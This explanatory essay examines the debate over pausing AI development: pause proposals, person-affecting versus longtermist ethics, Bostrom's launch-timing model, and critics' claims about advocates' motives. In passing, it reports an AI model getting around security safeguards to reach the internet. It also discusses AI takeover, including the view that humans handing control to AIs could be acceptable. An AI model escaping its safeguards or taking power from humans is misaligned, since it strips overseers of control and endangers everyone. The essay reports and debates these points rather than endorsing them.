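# Pausing AI and the value of present lives: the dispute over advocates' motives

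## What pause advocates ask for and what they are accused of

A pause in AI development is a halt or enforced slowdown in building more capable AI systems. Proposals range from a few months to several decades, and some people want a permanent ban. Most advocates worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. They think it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which writers on the subject call existential risk.

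Critics answer that a pause would also lead to deaths, because it would delay treatments that AI could produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could devise cures for all diseases. A woman with a cancer that no present drug can treat, for example, may die if a one-year pause delays a drug that AI would have produced next year. At Bostrom's rate, about 62 million people die worldwide each year. That is an upper bound on the deaths a one-year pause could lead to, since it includes accidents and wars and assumes that superintelligence would work as hoped and stop every death as soon as it arrived, but even a small fraction of it is a great many people. Some critics conclude that advocates who accept these deaths must care more about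 speculative people in the far future than about those now alive.

### Pauses, moratoriums and bans

The best-known early request for a pause was a March 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, circulated the letter, and Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor (2025) recalled in *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, declined to sign. In TIME, he wrote that six months was better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little.

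Most later proposals would end the pause when a condition is met rather than on a set date. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an international treaty against training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee their safety and keep them under democratic control. The ban would apply to models with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and any system that its makers expect to exceed GPT-4. The group accepts that nobody may ever find a way to make such systems safe, in which case it would never allow them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise propose a halt until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research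 Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. According to The Decoder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, told reporters that it was a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory proposes a treaty that would let development continue unless AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, at which point a pause would begin.

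People use "pause" and "moratorium" loosely, but Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on existential risk, distinguished them in an interview with Wiblin (2026). Development resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it, which is why Ord prefers one. By his definition, PauseAI wants a moratorium, despite its name.

Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, wants a permanent ban on all smarter-than-human AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would combine a ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI that would last until a new federal regulator had rules and review processes in place. The Act defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would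 apply well before AI was far more capable than people. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

These differences matter to the accusation because the possible loss of life grows with the length of the delay. On the same ceiling of 170,000 deaths a day, six weeks comes to about 7 million deaths, six months to 31 million and ten years to 620 million, and under a permanent ban the total would keep rising. Exemptions matter too. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, giving image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example, so medical research with such tools would continue. The loss would be whatever more general systems could have added. A critic can reply that general systems would provide most of the benefit, since an AI able to do the whole job of a medical researcher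 is worth far more than one that reads scans.

As of October 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The article also describes a plan by more than two dozen academics for a ten-year pause in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones.

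The pauses so far have been voluntary and brief. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, delayed the initial training of his company's next model by at least six weeks. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better models. He asked Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers and to give the government power to halt dangerous development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The newspaper also judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

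Many who want a full stop regard this as almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalled that he had compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the comparison to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

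### Whose lives count

Much of the dispute over motives depends on a distinction from moral philosophy. Suppose a medicine would give each of an island's hundred inhabitants ten more healthy years but leave them all sterile, and none of them minds being childless. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. The islanders should take the medicine, because they gain a thousand years of life between them and nobody is worse off. On an impersonal view, good lives count even if the people who would live them exist only because of our choice. The islanders should then refuse the medicine, because it would prevent all later generations from existing.

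In practice, a person-affecting view amounts to concern for people alive now and leaves out those who will be born in any case. Bostrom (2003) gives the usual explanation in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*. Any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. Someone born in 2080 after a ten-year pause would not have existed without it, so the pause cannot make them better or worse off.

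Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important reasons for or against what we do now. It usually rests on an impersonal view, because the existence of most people in the far future depends on present choices.

### "Astronomical Waste"

Critics who look for the source of pause advocates' supposed indifference often point to that 2003 essay. It is about technological progress in general and does not propose a pause. It opens with an argument for faster progress.

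Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support good lives, so every delay in settling space means fewer of those lives. Bostrom estimated how many are lost. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also counted biological humans alone. At ten billion per star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

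An impersonal utilitarian, someone who wants the largest possible total of well-being, has reason to hurry technology along but a stronger reason to reduce the risk that humanity never settles space. Bostrom summed up this advice as "Minimize existential risk!" The delays that people can influence last years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. If the usable future is one billion years long, a year's delay wastes a billionth of it. One extra percentage point of extinction risk wastes a hundredth of it in expectation, which is as bad as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years" for each point. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause is worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million.

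The result follows from any view that adds up welfare, does not count a person for less because many others exist, and does not discount the future, so it does not require strict utilitarianism. Bostrom thought it would still hold if those conditions were loosened somewhat.

Bostrom then asked what someone who counts only existing people should do. If none of those people will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. He placed that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, as a very important concern but not one that overrides all others.

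However, he did not think the assumption was safe. Medicine might learn to reverse ageing within the lifetime of people already born, and he thought it unwise to put the chance below about 1%. A living person could then have an enormously long life in excellent conditions, but only if both she and humanity survive. A cautious route that takes eighty years may be nearly certain to succeed for humanity and still come too late for her. Speed therefore matters more on a person-affecting view. When speed and safety conflict, an impersonal utilitarian should always choose safety, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of them dying in a catastrophe.

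That second conclusion depends heavily on the premise that extra centuries of life remain worth nearly as much as the first. Bostrom argued only that this was possible. He said that people who count only the living have a balance to strike, not that they should always hurry, and in 2026 he tried to calculate where that balance lies. Later writers have added to the confusion by reversing the meaning of "astronomical waste". Bostrom used the phrase for the value lost through delay, but many now use it for the value lost through extinction, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* records.

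### Four claims in one accusation

The claim that pause advocates do not care about people alive today can mean any of four things, each of which requires different evidence.

The harshest accusation is that pause advocates give no weight to people alive today. Nothing in "Astronomical Waste" implies that position. The paper counts each living person exactly as much as anyone else, so an advocate would need some further premise, or plain callousness, to give the living no weight.

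A subtler charge is swamping, in which the advocate counts every living person in full and possible future people at the same rate, but the future people are so numerous that the living can no longer affect the result. If 10²³ future people are possible, the eight billion alive now are less than one ten-trillionth of that number, so any cut in extinction risk bigger than one in ten trillion would outweigh the death of everybody now alive. To the woman with cancer, this may feel the same as having no weight, but an advocate whose concern for her is swamped will still fight for her treatment whenever the far future is not at stake.

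Or the critic may mean that advocates ignore the harm delay could do. Someone can value patients' lives as highly as any critic does without ever having asked how a pause would affect them. None of the seventeen questions in PauseAI's *FAQ* is about people who might die waiting for a cure. This omission is hard to interpret, because the writers may have overlooked the harm, thought it small or found it awkward to discuss. Not everyone who wants to slow AI down leaves the subject out. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with Amodei's father, who died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later, but still argues for slower progress in AI capabilities.

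The remaining possibility is that advocates simply think the risk is higher than their critics do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement names catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Anyone who believes that has enough reason to want a pause for the sake of people now living. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe may kill him before he reaches 65. PauseAI appeals to readers' concern for their own safety, rather than for future generations, when it asks whether they would board an aeroplane whose engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. The group cites 14% as the average estimate of a very bad outcome among AI researchers in general (the median is 5%).

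Only the claims of no weight and of swamped weight are about values. Ignoring a harm is a failure of attention or candour, though it can also be a weak sign of values, because people tend to overlook what matters little to them. A higher estimate of risk is a forecast, and people with the same values can disagree about a pause because their forecasts differ. For example, two people might both count only the eight billion people now alive and accept that a one-year pause would lead to 62 million deaths. One believes the pause would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points, which would save 160 million people in expectation, so she supports it. The other believes it would lower the chance by a tenth of a point, which would save 8 million, so he opposes it.

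The claims can also be true together. An advocate may hold an impersonal view and also believe that the risk to people alive today is enough on its own to justify a pause. She then does care about future people, but her support for the pause does not depend on that concern.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise kill him. Suppose the surgeon advises waiting, and the patient learns that the surgeon has a holiday booked. Whether waiting is right still depends on whether a safer operation will become available before the patient's heart fails. Similarly, the merits of a pause depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much a pause of a given length would reduce that likelihood, and how many cures it would delay. None of these depends on why someone proposes the pause. An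 advocate who cares only about the far future may therefore propose a pause that also saves people alive today.

Even an advocate who wants only to protect people alive today could get them killed by supporting a moratorium that backfires. Ord concedes that a moratorium might backfire by letting computing power accumulate and leaving many developers just below the permitted limit, ready to race once it lifts.

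An advocate's motives affect how far to trust their estimates. Few people can check a forecast of extinction for themselves, and the estimates from AI safety researchers that PauseAI cites range from 2% to 97%. Because these forecasts leave so much room for judgement, listeners have good reason to ask what the forecaster wants. Those motives are a reason to examine the forecast more closely, but they alone cannot show that it is too high or too low.

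Advocates' motives also affect how long a pause they can justify. By the arithmetic in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), an advocate who counts future people equally could wait centuries for a tiny gain in safety. One who counts only the living would have to give up far sooner, because the people she wants to protect would be dying in the meantime. Both might campaign for a six-month halt but disagree about an indefinite ban.

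## What each side says about the other's motives

Accelerationists, who want advanced AI sooner or at least oppose slowing it, say that pause advocates would sacrifice the sick. Researchers who study the harms of existing AI say that talk of extinction distracts from people whom today's systems hurt. Opponents of the race to superintelligence reply that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives for money and fame. Some of these charges rest on what the accused have written, while others are guesses about their values based on what they wrote or left out.

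### Patients and rounding errors

In a comment on Bostrom's 2026 paper, Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, accused pause advocates of neglecting living people. The paper had appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, and Barnett predicted a bad reception because it broke "a major taboo in the community" by saying that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people. He reminded the forum's readers that those billions include them, their parents and the rest of their families.

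Later in the discussion he admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. But he wrote that many people had told him speeding up AI would be wrong even at low risk, because so many future people are at stake. He answered that once more than 10²³ possible people are counted, the billions now alive "effectively become a rounding error". He called this a ghastly moral stance and said he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

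Barnett could have supported this charge of swamping by quoting a 2013 paper that Häggström cites, in which Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. By that reckoning, even a cut that small would outweigh all the deaths that a one-year pause could lead to.

However, Bostrom was not campaigning for a pause. Barnett quotes nobody who is campaigning for one, and he does not name the many people who spoke to him. Häggström, who opposes the race to superintelligence, wrote in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy.

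There is less evidence for the taboo. LessWrong's readers argued at length about the harm of delay in the comments on Bostrom's paper. One told Barnett he was attacking a straw man, because many people on the forum dread losing their own lives and their children's. Barnett had published his own case for speed in January on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and readers' votes gave it a net score of 64. Barnett's comment gives no example of anyone who suffered for raising the subject, though a taboo can exist despite a few open discussions, since people who fear disapproval keep quiet.

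That January essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), sets out the premises behind his charge. He thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, given that experts cannot agree on what housing rules will do over twenty or thirty. Hardly anyone would start a war today for benefits calculated over the next billion years, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. He also argues that people who believe an AI could kill everyone should believe it could cure them too. Yudkowsky has described an AI that quickly invents molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells, and Barnett replies that such machines could just as easily cure ageing.

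He also does not expect narrow medical AI, which a pause might exempt, to provide those cures. He points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose digital workers to do far more for health because they could do so many of the jobs involved. Finally, he believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a pause would hardly change the odds.

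Most of these premises are forecasts, and someone equally concerned about patients could dispute them. Barnett himself would accept a delay that improved safety enough.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that AI can save lives "if we let it", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), and he compared present medicine to the stone age. He also wrote, in lines quoted by Fortune (2023), that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". His firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation between its two founders.

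Murder normally requires an intention to kill, but Andreessen did not say that anyone wants the deaths he attributes to slowing AI. He wrote that his enemies were "not bad people—but rather bad ideas", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. His accusation is about the effects of a slowdown and is not evidence of what its supporters value. It is also very broad, since it would cover a company that held a model back for a month of safety tests.

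### Whether delaying a cure harms the patient

Andreessen and Barnett both assume that whoever blocks a cure is responsible for the deaths that follow. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper challenged this assumption, and the two sides debated it through a series of examples.

Barnett said he would call it harm if he had cancer and someone blocked the development of a cure until it was too late, even if that person preferred to call his loss a "foregone benefit".

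His opponent answered that a cancer patient may well be angry with the scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered the cure, or with the government agency that refused her a grant, but nobody sues them, because they only failed to help. People do sue the factory that released the carcinogen, because it caused the cancer.

Barnett replied that the scientist and the agency had merely declined to contribute, whereas a government would impose a pause by force. He argued that if the government forbids AI companies to speed up medicine, it harms you just as a gunman does by stopping a surgeon from saving your life.

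The opponent agreed about the gunman but did not think force explained it. A surgeon who walks away in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, without forcing anyone to do anything. Someone who makes a scientist retire against her will wrongs the scientist, but the patients she might have helped still cannot sue. The difference seems to be whether the patient already had a claim to the help. A patient on the operating table does, but in the opponent's view nobody has a right to the results of research that a scientist has not yet done, unless the public has already paid for it.

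Barnett asked why it mattered whether anyone could sue. He said he could not sue lawmakers whose rules led to billions of deaths, but he would fight those rules anyway. His opponent then conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but still blamed the disease rather than the people who slowed research. The opponent suggested that critics speak of the lives a pause would cost, as Bostrom does, rather than the harm it would do. People demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms than for one that fails to prevent harm, so the choice of word determines how much a pause advocate has to prove.

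Barnett seems right that blocking a willing rescuer is worse than declining to be one, but governments do block rescuers, often with good reason. Drug regulators forbid companies to sell a medicine until it has passed its trials. Some patients die waiting, and most people accept this because an untested drug can kill those who take it.

With superintelligence, the danger extends to people who never asked for the treatment. Suppose the surgeon's equipment might explode and kill everyone on the ward. An officer who keeps him out of the operating theatre leaves the patient to die, and whether she is right depends on how likely an explosion is and how soon safer equipment will arrive. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe sees the AI company as the polluting factory, even if it also makes medicines. A third commenter similarly objected that Barnett's cancer example assumes the cure does no serious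 damage to anyone else. Barnett then conceded how much his case depends on the risk being low.

An advocate who thinks killing is much worse than failing to save can support a pause to avoid building a machine that may kill people, and still want the woman with cancer to live as much as Barnett does.

Not every advocate can use this defence. The utilitarian in "Astronomical Waste" counts a death the same whether someone caused it or failed to prevent it. An advocate who relies on the paper's calculations to show how much future people matter cannot then say that deaths from delay count for less because nobody caused them.

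### Critics concerned with present harms

A second group of critics also says that people who warn of extinction neglect the living, but has different people in mind. The March 2023 pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the paper's listed authors, replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but called its talk of "powerful digital minds" hype and described longtermism as "a dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms.

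The harms they meant come from people and companies that use automated systems now. In the summary introducing DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the priorities for regulation are transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She added that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which had circulated the letter. Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

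The four authors said they were not surprised that such a letter came from a longtermist organisation. In a passage reposted by the blogger Axbom (2023), they associated the institute with a future in which "radically enhanced posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. The passage describes the institute without quoting it. They did quote the letter's phrases about digital minds, which show that its writers feared powerful AI but not whose lives they feared for. The four did not claim that every signatory shared the institute's vision. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed, which suggests they had expected better of them.

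Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the charge in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They traced longtermism and several related ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that these ideologies drive both the race to build general AI and the warnings about it. But an ideology's origins are poor evidence of what a particular supporter of a pause cares about, since most people who fear for their own lives have never read its founders.

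AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, has criticised longtermist reasoning in more detail. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to calculations in which even a 1% chance of catastrophe outweighs anything that affects only the present, such as building a hospital. They point out that the probabilities are experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss. They also think the method leaves out dignity and rights, which are hard to quantify. And they suspect it overlooks slower routes to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a global threat.

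Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, has directed to AI safety research. The figure does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to people whom AI harms today. It also doesn't show why the donors gave, because somebody who expected AI to kill her next year would fund the same research. Loi and colleagues say that their own suspicion about overlooked risks needs empirical study.

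Two of their complaints fit pause advocates badly. They say that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as inevitable and leave citizens no choice, and they cite Yudkowsky's TIME article as a pessimistic example. But he wrote that article to demand that governments shut down AI development. They also say that longtermists conveniently choose risks that don't threaten AI companies' business. That may be a fair criticism of companies that fund safety research while building ever larger models, but a ban on training those models would directly hurt their business.

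AlgorithmWatch says in the paper that it takes long-term risks seriously, and it accepts that future people matter. It objects to a calculation that lets them outweigh everyone else.

Both groups of critics complain that speculation about the future crowds out people alive today, but they have different people in mind. Barnett means patients whom an AI that does not yet exist might cure. AlgorithmWatch means, for example, workers who train AI systems and people who suffer discrimination by algorithms. Barnett expects AI to become enormously capable, while "Stochastic Parrots" treats much of that expectation as hype. He also wants fewer restrictions on AI, whereas the other critics want more. Andreessen's manifesto lists both "tech ethics" and "existential risk" among its enemies.

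Loi and colleagues cite the manifesto as a more optimistic relative of longtermism because it too is oriented towards the future. To them, Barnett's cured patients and Bostrom's space settlers are both hypothetical. The critics concerned with present harms attacked the 2023 letter, but not on the grounds that a pause would delay cures, so their criticism does not support that accusation. Experiments would be needed to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and neither group offers any in these texts.

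### Profit, glory and indifference

When Barnett said that faster AI would save billions of lives, one commenter doubted that a wish to help people, living or future, was driving the race, and thought prestige, profit and an arms race between companies explained it better. Häggström similarly thinks Dario Amodei is probably moved more by glory and ambition than by money. He cites the last paragraph of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which praises humanity's courage in dark circumstances and ends "We have no time to lose". Häggström thinks it shows a man who imagines himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future.

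The quotation shows that Amodei was in a hurry and saw the moment in heroic terms. Häggström infers that Amodei wants glory, but someone who sincerely hoped to save patients like Amodei's father might have written the same paragraph. Amodei has since asked for slower progress, although Häggström considers the slowdown trivial.

In his essay, Amodei also criticises the other side, writing of "doomers" with sensationalist social media accounts and "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thinks people who do not build AI systems every day badly overestimate how well they can predict AI behaviour from first principles. Unlike Barnett, he questions their judgement and tone in these passages, not how much they care about the living. Häggström replied that it is hard to avoid sounding like science fiction when discussing Amodei's own plan to build "a country of geniuses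 in a datacenter".

Bostrom, whose paper favours moving quickly towards superintelligence, grants in a footnote that some people may want speed for selfish reasons such as glory, profit and influence, though he names nobody. Such motives could change how much risk a person accepts. A patient and a company founder of the same age might agree on every forecast. Both would die if superintelligence went wrong and both would get its cures if it went well, but the founder would also become one of the richest and most famous people in history. The founder therefore has a selfish reason to accept worse odds than the patient would.

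Some accusations of selfishness go further and fail. One writer claimed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is having a bunker built and so is not worried about losing an AI race. Barnett answered that if AI causes human extinction, Altman will die too. Even if the bunker saved him, the economy would be ruined and many people he knew would be dead. An AI developer may well want profit or fame, but that does not make him indifferent to a catastrophe that would take both away.

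Other critics accused Bostrom himself of indifference. One commenter compared leaving future people out of the calculation to working out what someone should do if they wanted to live and did not care whom they killed. The commenter also thought that this omission misrepresented living people, who want humanity to continue, and argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise led a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave their successors large debts.

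He also said that the person-affecting view was not his considered position. He was working out what it implies, as he had done with an impersonal view in earlier papers, for which some people who hate longtermism had attacked him fiercely. So critics have now accused him both of caring too much about future people and of not caring about them at all. In both cases, critics took a paper that explores a moral view as a statement of its author's own values.

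### Consent

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers his own comparison to an operation that a patient will die without, because a roulette player can survive by refusing to play. One commenter objected that surgeons ask their patients first, whereas Bostrom's paper seems to let a utilitarian planner decide whether and when everyone has the operation.

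Häggström had insisted on informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring everyone to agree would amount to a complete ban, which even he finds excessive. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he sees "a shockingly elitist mindset" in the omission.

Like PauseAI's silence about delayed cures, the omission proves little about motives. Bostrom replied to the commenter that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform that decision no matter who ought to make it. But he added that the processes that settle the matter will probably not be the most legitimate ones. This supports Häggström's fear that nobody will ask the public, though it does not show that Bostrom opposes asking them.

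Consent is a problem for pause advocates as well. The woman with cancer has not agreed to wait for her drug, but her government may make her wait. Barnett favours a presumption of liberty partly because imposing caution on a whole society requires coercion. Häggström's majority test could also apply to a moratorium, and whichever way the vote went, a minority would face a risk of death that it had voted against.

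### Replacing humanity

The most serious countercharge is that some people who want faster AI would accept the end of humanity if machines took its place. Häggström calls people who favour this outcome "successionists" and says that Bostrom is not one of them.

Barnett's statements come closer to that view. He wrote that a hunter-gatherer tribe might have seen farming as an existential risk because it threatened everything the tribe valued. He predicts that humans and AIs will live together peacefully and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. But he adds, "We are not the only people in history," and says the outcome matters for the AIs too, whether or not it is peaceful.

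In another comment, Barnett says it would be wrong for AIs to seize power by force. But if people hand it over willingly through law and trade, he thinks the result will probably be good, or at least neutral, and he hopes his work will help bring that about. His words therefore support the charge that he would accept humans giving up control of the world, but not the charge that he would be content to see people die. He calls the destruction of humanity an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, even though he thinks an AI civilisation might carry on afterwards.

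He admits that this is a gamble. He thinks the chance of a violent takeover is small enough to accept, even if a pause would lower it, because faster AI could save billions of lives. Those billions of people would also be exposed to the risk, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

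## How much risk someone who counted only living people would accept

If pause advocates resist faster AI only because they count future people, then someone who counted only people alive today should want superintelligence soon. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom looked for the launch date that would give living people the most life, and his answers range from today to never. By "launch" he means the moment superintelligence is deployed, though he grants that it may arrive gradually.

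### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest version, people must either launch superintelligence today or give it up forever. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average living person has 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Somebody who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

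Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing otherwise, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for example because ageing proved too hard to reverse, the 1,400 would become 60, and the highest tolerable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, the highest tolerable risk would rise to 67%.

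The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year life expectancy, and it depends on everyone getting those years. If only one person in a hundred received the treatments and the rest lived out their usual 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the tolerable risk would drop to 25%. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit most.

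In a footnote, Bostrom also allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the second bargain. Although the first might be defended as fairer, since everybody runs the same risk, the second would leave about 250 million people alive, which most of those about to die would presumably prefer to leaving nobody. Anyone who finds the second bargain monstrous has reason to doubt that average life expectancy captures everything living people care about.

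### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the danger. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe shrinks by a fixed fraction each year before the launch, while a fixed fraction of people die. He sets the death rate at 1 in 40 a year to match the 40 years of remaining life.

If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting one year cuts it by five percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but each had only an even chance of surviving the launch, so the loss equals about 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. As the risk shrinks, each further tenth is a smaller gain, and those who die in the meantime lose a better chance of a long life. The gain stops exceeding the loss after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%, so that is the best time to launch.

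In general, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the speed at which the risk falls (0.105 if it falls by a tenth a year). This is a rearrangement of the formula in Bostrom's appendix. If the risk starts below that level, the best date is today. If it starts at 20%, only slightly above, the best delay is eight months.

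Very slow safety research can make waiting pointless. At a starting risk of 50%, someone who expects the risk to fall by 1% a year should launch at once, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the reduction in risk. If the risk falls by half each year, she should wait 3.9 years. If it falls by nine tenths, she should wait only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. Waits are longest when the risk is very high and progress is slow. For instance, a risk of 99% that falls by a thousandth each year justifies a delay of 58 years.

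### Discounting and the value of extra years

These results are calculated as if a year of life in the distant future mattered as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years then count as about 33, and the ordinary 40 as 18. In the now-or-never choice, discounting alone lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to 44%.

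Better lives after the launch are a reason to launch sooner, since each year of delay is another year of the worse kind of life. But this effect is limited. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, someone who discounted at 3% and faced a 50% risk that fell by a tenth each year should still wait about three and a half years, because she has to survive the launch to benefit from it.

People may also value their hundredth extra year less than their first. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore uses estimates from health economics under which twice as many years are worth only about 1.7 times as much. Those estimates come from choices about lives of ordinary length, so nobody knows whether they hold over centuries.

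The table gives Bostrom's best delays in four cases, as he adds these considerations.

| What counts | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year | 80% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay | 14.3 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
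| Discounted, with life after launch twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay | 27.1 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as the assumed level of patience changes. Two people who count only the living and agree about AI could therefore disagree about a pause because one is more patient.

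In most of these cases, the risk at launch would still be high. Under the last set of assumptions, if the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, people would launch when the chance of killing everyone was still 21%. If it fell by only a hundredth each year, they would launch at 48%. They would accept such odds because they would otherwise keep dying at a rate of 2.5% a year.

### A pause near the end

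Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore divides the wait into the period before such a system exists and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

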